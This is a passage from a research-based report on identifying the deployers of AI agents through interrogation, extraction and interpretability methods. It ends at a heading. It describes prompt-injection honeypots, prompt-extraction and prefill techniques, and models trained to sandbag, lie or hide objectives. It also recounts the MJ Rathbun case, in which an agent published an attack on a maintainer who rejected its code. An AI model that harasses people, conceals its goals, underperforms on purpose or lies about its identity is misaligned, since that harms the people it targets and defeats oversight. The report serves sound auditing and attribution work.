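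They counted a guess as approximately right if it contained at least 90 per cent of the true prompt's words in the same order, with gaps allowed. On this measure they recovered between 68 and 95 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. More importantly for an investigator, the method's confidence scores usually indicated whether a guess was right. High-confidence guesses were right more than 90 per cent of the time on most of the models and about 80 per cent on the weakest, Alpaca-7B. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and most of the prompts were short.

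When a service might block its prompt from appearing in English, the team asked for it in other languages and translated the replies back. If the Finnish and Japanese versions matched, for example, that was again a sign that the text was real.

Zheng and colleagues updated the idea with an agent that chooses its own questions, and tried it on 41 commercial models. They scored how well the results agreed in meaning, rather than exact wording, across repeats of one approach and across different approaches. In tests where they knew the true prompt, this agreement score correlated at 0.94 with closeness to that prompt. Results varied on coding agents with public prompts. Closeness in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

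They report successful recovery from all 41 models, counting an agreement score of at least 0.7 as success. They acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, this score measures agreement, not accuracy. Only 2 per cent of the recovered prompts were word for word, and 68 per cent contained little beyond a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model can produce those principles consistently because of its training, even if no system prompt contains them, so agreement alone is weak evidence that a text came from the deployer.

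A control group helps with this. Suppose an agent monitors furniture prices. An investigator asks 20 copies of it what their instructions are, then removes the system prompt and memory files from another 20 copies and asks them the same question.

| Detail in the reply | Original files (of 20) | Files removed (of 20) | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must not help with anything illegal | 20 | 19 | The model's training |
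| It checks prices at three named shops | 18 | 0 | The deployer's files |
| It reports to someone called Ines | 15 | 0 | The deployer's files |
| It works for OpenAI | 12 | 11 | The model's training |

The ban on illegal activity would rank first by agreement alone, but it doesn't help identify the deployer. The name Ines is much more useful. It appeared in none of the 20 control replies, although with so few replies, the true rate at which the model invents it could be as high as about 14 per cent. Even at that rate, the chance of getting it in 15 or more of 20 replies is roughly one in a billion, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. The name could still come from an error already in the files, since the agent might have misread a message weeks ago and written the wrong name in its memory.

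Names also need exact comparison. Two recovered prompts that differ only in the employer they name may still get a high similarity score if the score is based on meaning, but the employer's name is what an investigator cares about. A paraphrase can also lose the deployer's spelling mistakes and odd phrases, which may be the best clues to who wrote the prompt.

### Why models misname themselves

Agents often give the wrong name for their own model, even when they aren't concealing anything. Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. Users had already reported that GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 and that ByteDance's Seed called itself ChatGPT. About a year later, Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five of those named OpenAI, the most common wrong answer.

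A model has no built-in knowledge of what it is. It learns its name only if the developer teaches it during training or someone puts the name in its context. Otherwise, it bases its answer on its training text, which contains many conversations with ChatGPT and other well-known systems. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may just be giving the most familiar answer.

The two teams explain the errors differently. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and found them too different for one model to be a copy of another, so they attributed the errors to hallucination (confident invention). Zheng and colleagues think the more persistent cases come from training on the outputs of leading models. Both could be right, because a developer can train a model on ChatGPT's answers without copying ChatGPT's own model. In either case, a wrong name reflects the model's training data and doesn't help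 identify who deployed it.

Repeating the question does not fix these errors. Six of the 11 confused models never named the right developer, however Zheng and colleagues asked. Three corrected themselves when the researchers confronted them with information about the service they were running on. An investigator who relied on agreement between repeated answers would have been confident about six wrong ones.

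Newer models still give the names of older ones. Pasquini and colleagues ran 15 recent models as hacking agents, and 13 claimed at least once to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 12 gave the name GPT-4o. These claims are harder to interpret than answers in a conversation, because an agent trying to get past a login form may just be entering something that looks acceptable.

The harness can be a better source than the model's self-knowledge. In one of these runs, an agent gave its model as "openrouter/mistralai/mistral-medium-3-5". The first part names the inference provider OpenRouter, and the agent may well have copied the whole string from its settings. If so, it revealed where its model calls went, which is more useful for attribution than the model's name.

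### Questions placed where the agent will read them

If the agent accepts no messages, an investigator can put the question in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command. Security researchers call this a prompt injection when the text is meant to make the model follow instructions its deployer did not give.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried questioning agents on the open internet for the research group Palisade. They ran deliberately vulnerable servers and placed instructions in the login banner, some files and the replies to common commands. One reply mentioned a secret command that worked only with the name of the first US president, which a simple attack program would be unlikely to supply. If the visitor gave the name, the server asked for the visitor's original purpose and goals. They put that request second because agents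 in tests had been more likely to follow a small extra instruction than to reveal their system prompt.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which possibly came from AI agents. Reworr and Volkov used speed to separate agents from people, since their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. One visitor answered the planted question that quickly, but the researchers could not get its system prompt. Another took more than ten seconds between many commands and was probably a person playing along. The experiment showed that a planted question can reach an unknown attacker, but it did not identify who had deployed an agent.

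Models have since become much better at noticing such instructions. Pasquini and colleagues put a published injection on a decoy server to ask visitors for their model and harness. In 30 runs with five models, the agents sent something to the reporting address 27 times but never gave their own model's name. Every agent recognised the text as an injection during the attack. Some warned their deployer, and one suggested in its report that other agents should treat the address as a trap. An investigator who plants a clumsy question may therefore alert the deployer they are trying to identify.

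Building the question into the decoy service worked far better. The decoy used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to offer keys and passwords that the agent was seeking. The server refused any connection that left the field for the model's name blank. The exchange contained no instructions to do anything outside the model's task. The agent gave its model's true name in 14 of 15 runs.

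The agent often gave other names as well. In the main evaluation, which covered three decoy services, 32 per cent of runs included at least one false name. A Grok model sent 123 connection requests under 69 different strings and gave its true name once. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six older model names before its own. The first name given in a run identified the right model 76 per cent of the time. Pasquini and colleagues raised this to 89 per cent by skipping malformed entries and names that agents commonly borrow, then taking the first name left.

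Their traps were designed to identify the model and harness, not the deployer. A service could likewise require a company name or contact address, but a hacking agent would probably invent one. One agent identified its client program as "netherby-recon", taking "netherby" from the decoy. The method might work better on an agent that needs to give true details to finish its task. An agent ordering goods, for instance, has to give an address where someone can collect them and a working means of payment.

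### The MJ Rathbun case

Early in 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent, whose operator was unknown, then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him, and later an apology.

The deployer came forward anonymously in mid-February. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces parts of the statement. The deployer described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept the deployer's personal data away from it. The deployer also switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

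By this account, the deployer supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the deployer usually told it to respond without asking. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, and after the criticism began, told the agent only to "act more professional". The deployer did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for another six days.

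The deployer published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. A separate post on the agent's blog, written in the agent's voice, gave more of its configuration. The post's copy of the file matched the deployer's except that the last several lines were missing. Shambaugh cautioned that the post might be incomplete or inaccurate.

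This agreement would support the recovered prompt more strongly if the two copies were independent, but the deployer could also publish on the agent's blog and might have written or edited both. The gap at the end is less suspicious than it looks. The deployer's version ends by inviting the agent to update the file, as OpenClaw's standard template also does, and an agent could easily have cut the text short while copying it. The match makes it more likely that the agent used the file, but it doesn't show who wrote the combative lines or when.

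Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put 75 per cent on the agent having written and published the article without the deployer's direction or approval. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, from the code change through the attack to the apology, and had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could. Its writing had the usual marks of AI text, while the deployer's statement had spelling mistakes and a different voice. The apostrophes also differed, which suggested that the deployer had written the statement in a word processor. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which seemed unlikely if the deployer had wanted to cause trouble.

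Within that 75 per cent, Shambaugh could not tell whether the deployer had written an aggressive persona or the agent had gradually edited itself into one. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggested that a person had written some lines, but others read like a model's work. The deployer claimed not to know when some of the key lines had appeared. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the deployer wrote several lines, the agent added to them, and the deployer became too interested in the result to stop it.

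Shambaugh put the chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent. The deployer was anonymous, had waited six days to come forward and had a reason to play down their part. They could have sent the agent messages at any time during those 59 hours, and outsiders had logs only of its activity on GitHub, which hosts the project. The SOUL.md file might also have been made up. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, which could have been a motive, but Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely to have created it.

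Shambaugh gave the last 5 per cent to the possibility that a person was pretending to be an agent or prompting a chatbot by hand. No agent was known to have done anything like this before. Shambaugh also cited an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

None of the three explanations identifies the deployer. Questioning the agent might have produced a list of its accounts and vendors, but the deployer had kept personal data off the machine, so the agent may never have had access to the deployer's name. Each vendor would have had records of only part of the agent's activity, though even one vendor might have had a customer's payment details. Shambaugh found a few clues to the deployer's location and background and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account.

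## Agents trained or instructed to stay silent

MJ Rathbun's deployer protected their name by keeping personal data off the agent's machine. If an agent can access its deployer's name, the deployer has to protect it with an instruction, training or a passphrase, and each of these can fail.

### From an instruction to real ignorance

The deployer can add a line to the system prompt telling the agent not to say who it works for. This is the weakest protection because the deployer's name is in the same prompt, so methods for recovering system prompts can recover both.

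A deployer who can change the weights can train the model to refuse instead of instructing it to. This leaves no instruction to recover, and the refusal usually holds up better against persistent questions. The deployer needs either an open model or a vendor's training service, and the vendor would probably keep a record of the customer and the job.

A passphrase is harder still to get past. The model behaves as if it knows nothing until someone enters a particular phrase, so the investigator may not even realise that there is one to find. Guessing it is impractical. Four words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 give nearly 4 quadrillion combinations, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 100,000 years.

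*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could spot such a lock, using models that hid an ability instead of a name. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, catching one locked model, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three unlocked ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The locked models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their poor results looked natural. The first team had also given unlocked models odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

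Training on a single correct example from the relevant test removed the lock and restored full performance, but examples from other tests did not. This would probably help little in recovering a deployer's name, because the investigator would have to already know the name to train the model to give it.

The passphrase may be easier to find than the deployer's name. If the deployer ever used it on the seized machine, a transcript may contain it. An examiner who has the model's weights can also try the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which inspects the weights without running the model. In all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the method's top candidate was a token from the phrase that set off the hidden behaviour. Knowing one token narrows the search for the full phrase.

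Interrogation can't reveal the deployer's name if the agent never had it. If two deployers use the same model and give it identical prompts, files and tools, the agent is equally likely to give any particular reply whichever of them deployed it. An interrogator therefore can't tell the deployers apart, however many questions they ask.

This protection makes the agent much harder for the deployer to use. The agent can't use the deployer's existing accounts, contacts or payment card, or work from documents that identify the deployer. The deployer has to set up separate accounts, keep identifying details out of every message, and find a way to collect the results or the money. Each of those arrangements may leave a record with an outside company.

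An agent that doesn't know who deployed it can give the same answer in a chat as one that is hiding it. If questioning fails, the investigator has learned little about whether the agent knows.

### Experiments with planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted secrets in models themselves, so that they could score each technique against the right answer. They made three kinds of model:

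- **Secret word.** A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B plays a guessing game. It gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it.
- **Encoded instruction.** A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. It follows the second instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but won't reveal what it was.
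- **User's gender.** Another version of Gemma answers questions about health or clothes as though the user were a woman, or in a second version a man. When the user asks, it denies knowing.

The researchers trained the models on examples that depended on the secret and examples of refusing to disclose it. They also added ten times as much unrelated conversation. In an earlier draft, they left out the unrelated conversation for the word and gender models, and the secret showed up so strongly in those models' internal activity that it was unrealistically easy to read.

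A smaller model acted as the investigator. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange, and whatever a technique added. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored how close the best of the five came to the instruction's meaning.

Some techniques needed only text. The researchers showed the model many invented conversations in which an assistant gives secrets away. They also wrote the start of its answer, or had it write the user's next message. For comparison, they also made its word choice more random.

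Other techniques used the model's internal activity. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The "logit lens" applies the model's final step to a middle layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. A simpler variant looks for the tokens in the model's vocabulary whose own numbers are most similar to those in the middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained tool, splits the activity into features that often match recognisable topics. The researchers ranked these features with the formula

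score = average strength × log(1 / frequency)

where the strength is measured at chosen points in the prompt and the frequency is the share of general text in which the feature is active. A feature active at one token in 10,000 therefore scores about 13 times as high as an equally strong feature active at every second token. The last technique, fuzzing, adds random noise to the activity in the hope of disrupting the concealment.

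In the harder of two tests, the exchange was a direct demand for the secret, and the model usually refused to reveal it. The figures are percentages, except those for the instruction, which are similarity scores out of 100.

| What the investigating model received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply after many examples of disclosure | 2 | 18 | 56 |
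| Reply with more random wording | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| Reply after fuzzing | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Autoencoder features, shown as tokens | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Autoencoder features, described in words | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Completion of a started answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The user's message, written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The gender column starts from a coin toss, so a result of 57 is barely an improvement.

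Internal activity revealed much more when the model was using its secret. In the easier test, where the secret-word model gave its usual hints, the investigating model found the word 42 per cent of the time from the hints alone and 62 to 85 per cent of the time with evidence from internal activity. The same kind of evidence from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret, cut the investigating model's success to 30 per cent or less, so the useful signal came from the secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain the gap between the two tests by noting that a model can refuse a direct demand without retrieving the secret. An examiner with the weights should therefore record the activity while the agent is doing work that depends on its deployer's identity, such as signing a message.

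### Why a started answer can bring out a secret

A language model processes a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and extends it one token at a time. Chat software normally has the model write only the assistant's turns, but anyone who controls the raw text can make the model continue from any point.

When a model is trained to keep a secret, the training examples show someone asking about the secret and the assistant declining to disclose it. The training therefore has its strongest effect near the start of the reply, where the refusal usually comes. If the investigator writes that start, for example "My secret is:", the model continues from there, and the secret is a likely way to finish the sentence if the model has that information. The model could still break off and refuse, but its training probably contained few refusals in mid-sentence.

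An investigator can avoid the assistant's turn by having the model write the user's turn instead. The investigator supplies a short exchange in which the assistant declines to say who deployed it but invites a guess, then starts the user's next turn with "Yes, it's:" and lets the model continue. The model has to predict what a user who has guessed correctly would write. Its refusal examples all showed the assistant refusing, so they should have less influence on what it writes as the user, but it can still draw on the knowledge that makes a correct guess likely.

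This explanation began as a hypothesis, and the results from the secret-word model fit it. Training had strongly suppressed one English word in that model, so changing the speaker helped little. When the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the success rate rose noticeably.

If an investigator starts the agent's answer with "I work for", almost any model will supply a name, even if it doesn't know who deployed it. Investigators therefore also need to try this technique on control copies without the deployer's files.

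The results are less consistent on models not built for experiments. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese open models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answer these questions falsely but occasionally give the facts. Writing the start of the model's answer for it generally helped. Having the model write the user's turn lowered honesty scores, partly because one model wrote very short messages and the other went on to give censored answers.

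The most effective prompting method dropped the conversation markers and presented a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question after a censored AI does. Showing the model 16 earlier questions with truthful answers also worked well, and even unrelated earlier exchanges helped. Both methods worked on much larger models, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. After further training on honest answers about other subjects, one smaller model disclosed 73 per cent of the facts over ten replies, up from 26 per cent, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

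The finding about earlier exchanges is the most useful of these for an investigator who has only a chat window, because anyone can ask a series of harmless factual questions before asking who runs the agent. Starting the agent's answer or writing a user's turn requires control of the raw text.

### The hidden-objective game

A model can also be trained to hide its motive. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing why. Four teams investigated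 the model without being told its objective, and three identified it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Those successes are therefore less encouraging for an investigator, who would have a deployer's training data only if it was on a seized machine or a vendor supplied it.

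Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were again key to winning.

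To judge investigative tools on more than one model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Before this last step, the models often confessed readily when asked.

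The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten predictions. It succeeded if any of them matched the behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Tools that let it write the start of the model's answers or have the model write the user's turn made no difference at first, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When a second model wrote varied prompts for these tools and ran them all, the success rate rose to between 52 and 58 per cent.

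The tools' gains depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Investigators succeeded on average 51 per cent of the time with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but only 22 per cent of the time with models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A deployer who trains a model carefully could therefore defeat most of the tools that worked on the easier models.

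One case comes close to recovering the name of an organisation. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. However, the organisation a model favours may not be the one that deployed it, since a hostile deployer could train a model to favour anyone.

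Pressing for honesty can also backfire. When the researchers altered some models' internal activity to push them towards honest answers, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22 per cent overall.

### Tools that turn internal activity into text

Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. The examiner runs the suspect model on some text, copies its activity at chosen tokens into the oracle, and can then ask, "What is the secret word?" The oracle was trained on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and passages whose neighbouring words it had to predict, but none of them used activity from a secret-keeping model.

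On the models built by Cywiński and colleagues, the oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of examining internal activity. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59 per cent against 52. It was often wrong, and it answered even when it had little evidence, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on secret-keeping models, one possible remedy, can leave the oracle unable to recognise particular concepts.

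A natural language autoencoder works without prepared questions. One model turns the activity into a written explanation, and a second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activity)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Investigating agents used these explanations to work out the hidden objective in the Marks model without access to its training data. Some explanations named the fictitious Oxford study.

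The explanations tend to get the theme right but are often wrong about the specific details needed for attribution. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so an examiner should look for a name that keeps coming up.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this kind of tool on twelve altered models that hinted at a secret word. The tool had been trained only on the original versions, yet its explanations named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. An examiner could therefore start with a tool made for an open model, even if the deployer has since trained the model further.

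Another approach makes the suspect model describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) gave hundreds of copies of one model known habits, then trained a single small addition to the weights that made each copy state its own habit. An examiner can attach the same addition to an unfamiliar model derived from the same original. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The paper reports 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their best prompting tool, so the advantage may be tiny.

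The adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases in a replica of the Marks model, compared with two without it, but never got the model to state the objective behind them. It also makes models claim habits they don't have. In tests on the two locked models from the game run by Taylor and colleagues, 33 per cent of replies described deliberate underperformance, but so did 16 per cent of replies from models that weren't hiding any ability, so a single confession would give an investigator only weak evidence.

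### A deployer's name is a different kind of secret

Most of these experiments trained the secret into the model's weights with hundreds or thousands of examples. A deployer's name is more likely to appear once, in a prompt or a file, and a deployer who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to train their name into the model.

The encoded instruction is the closest match, since it is in the prompt and appears only once. Its near-perfect results suggest that refusing may not keep a name in the agent's context secret if the investigator can write the start of its answer. But the model was following that instruction in every reply. An agent that scans servers may never use its deployer's name, so there may be much less internal activity about the name to read.

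Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could recover facts about people. They trained models on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each of 100 fictional characters, but did not train them to conceal anything. They then showed a model only a character's name and asked the oracle, which reads the model's internal activity, about details such as the character's favourite food or country of origin. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time on open models and 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asking the open models directly worked much better, producing the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

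The researchers also knew the right answers, and told their investigating models what kind of secret to look for. A real investigator has to pick the true name out of many false ones. If the true name appears in 7 per cent of 200 replies and no false name appears in more than 1 per cent, the true name will stand out, with about 14 mentions against two at most. But if the model names OpenAI by default in 30 per cent of replies, the true name will come second, with far fewer mentions. Comparing the model's replies with those of control copies would help.

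The degree of capture determines which of these techniques an investigator can use.

| Degree of capture | Techniques available | Most relevant result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | Direct questions, harmless questions first, other languages | Ordinary conversation revealed 35.5 per cent of behaviours in AuditBench | The investigator can't choose where the model starts writing, and a filter may remove the question |
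| Seized machine, model at a vendor | Also starting the answer or writing the user's turn, if the vendor's service allows it | Scores of 96 and 97 on the encoded instruction | The name may be missing from the prompt and files |
| Weights in hand | All of them, including oracles, autoencoders and adapters | Oracles found 21 per cent of secret words | The weights may contain nothing about the deployer |
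| Cooperating vendor | Any of them, on a restored session | Autoencoders exposed the hidden objective in a version of Claude | The vendor's logs may no longer hold the session |

Examining a model's internal activity is more useful for finding out what its training made it do than for recovering a name. If its training made it favour a particular company, for example, that may suggest who trained it.

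## Checking whether the answer is true

Suppose an agent caught sending fake invoices to hospital suppliers says under questioning that it works for a haulage company called Tolvane Freight. That may be true, but an agent can name the wrong company for several reasons, most of which don't involve lying.

| How the false name arises | Does the agent treat it as true? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
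| Invention: the model had no name and produced a plausible one | Not in any stable way | Fresh copies give different names, or copies without the deployer's files give the same one |
| Planted belief: the deployer wrote a false name into the system prompt or memory | Yes | Outside records don't fit the name |
| Trained or instructed lie: the deployer taught the agent to name someone else | No | Signs of lying in its reasoning, replies or internal activity |
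| Injected text: a third party put the name in an e-mail, web page or file that the agent read | Often | The name disappears when the investigator removes that text |
| Leading question: the investigator mentioned the name first | It may only be agreeing | Other copies accept a rival company just as readily |

Lie detection has a chance of working only if the agent knows its answer is false, and that can depend on the wording of a single instruction. An agent told "If anyone asks, say you work for Tolvane" can tell that the name is a cover story, but one told only "You work for Tolvane" may believe it.

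Researchers usually call a model's statement a lie only if the model believes it is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large set of test questions, separates honesty (whether a model states what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are right). It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed. They then asked again under pressure, for example while the model played a company's spokesperson, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie.

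A deployer can add one sentence to an agent's system prompt falsely telling it that it works for Tolvane. The agent would then give the same answer both times, and it would pass even a perfect lie detector because it wouldn't be lying.

Some cases fall between a lie and a belief. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may hold different beliefs while playing a spokesperson. The same might be true of an agent with a detailed persona as a Tolvane employee. They also found that, in a significant minority of cases, models dropped their earlier answer and agreed with a user's wrong opinion. GPT-5, which they used to check the results, often classified these as not lies, and some were probably random changes by an unsure model. A lie detector is therefore a poor way to find out whether the investigator's own question produced the name.

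### False flags before and after AI agents

A false flag is evidence that someone plants to make another party look responsible. Hackers used false flags long before they had AI agents. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The malware contained a Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's development tools add to a program to record which tools built it. The header exactly matched those in samples from Bluenoroff, part of the Lazarus group, which has links to North Korea.

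The security company Kaspersky began to doubt this match after its researchers visited an affected site in South Korea, where the attack's motives and methods did not fit Lazarus. They checked each feature of the header by hand and found that the header did not match the code in the same file. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that the malware's developers had deliberately copied the header from Bluenoroff's samples. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

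A false resemblance can be accidental. Cisco Talos, another security team that studied the malware, pointed out that two groups may take code from the same source. But the Rich header was forged, and Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the program and with evidence from outside the file.

Unlike a forged header, an agent with planted evidence inside it can answer questions about that evidence. If an investigator asks what Tolvane does, who the agent's contact is there, and why a haulage company would bill hospital suppliers, the agent will probably give reasonable answers, perhaps using real facts about the company from its training. The forger didn't have to write those answers or think of the questions. The agent can also offer an explanation when the investigator points out a contradiction.

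However, each answer the agent gives is a new claim that the investigator can check, and the forger is not there to correct it. For example, if 40 fresh copies of the agent all name Tolvane but give 15 different names for the manager there, the company's name was probably in the files and the manager's was not. The company's name could still be true, since a real deployer may never have told the agent who the manager was, but the inconsistent answers show that the agent's confident account is based on little information.

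### How well lie detectors work

Lie detectors can still help if the agent has the true name, or at least has information that the name it gives is false. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed an early method in 2023 that does not examine the suspect statement at all. After the statement, the investigator asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions on unrelated matters. For each question, the method compares how likely the model was to answer yes or no:

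x = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)

A simple classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement was a lie. The weights come from earlier examples of known lies and truths. The method can work only if lying detectably changes how the model answers other questions.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the method scored an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

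A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, so the investigator needs the model's weights. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive replies.

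Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then compared both methods with a new probe. It asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads its internal activity at the moment it answers yes or no. They used two kinds of liar:

- **Models told to lie.** The researchers gave 31 open models trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, along with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying. Half of these prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if someone challenged it.
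- **Models trained to lie.** They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning and denied it in their replies.

The researchers also tested whether some of the trained models really held the hidden belief by giving them tasks that depended on it. When one model translated a sentence into French, it used feminine forms, although nobody had told it that the user was a woman.

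The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears. Chance is again 0.5. The first column covers the two Qwen models before the training.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

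A detector that catches 40 per cent of lies and clears 90 per cent of honest replies would score 0.65. Its result might justify rechecking an answer, but would be much too weak to clear or accuse a company.

The training doesn't explain all of the drop. When the researchers gave ordinary models the instructions behind the gender secret, without any training, the two older methods still performed near chance, while the new probe scored 0.85. The older methods had apparently learned to recognise some kinds of lie but not this one. Hopkins and colleagues found the same weakness in a different kind of detector, after training Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training examples, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reported in 2026 that all five probes it tested rated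 honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar set of examples. An investigator rarely has confirmed examples of an agent lying about its deployer, so any detector will be applied to a kind of lie it wasn't trained on.

Simply asking a capable model can work better. Hopkins and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 from Qwen3-235B without special training. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "did you lie?". *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, by Anthropic researchers, describes five test settings in which models made statements they believed to be false. Asking the models separately to classify their own statements gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. General honesty training also raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent, but retraining a captured agent changes the model being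 questioned. Asking for a verdict on a transcript doesn't require access to the weights, so it is one of the few methods an investigator can use with only a chat window.

These results are hard to compare because the researchers may not always have been testing lies. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. A model may only have learned to give a certain reply to a certain question. In that case, a detector that finds no lie is right, even though the researchers mark it wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels against full background information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

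### Models trained to evade detection

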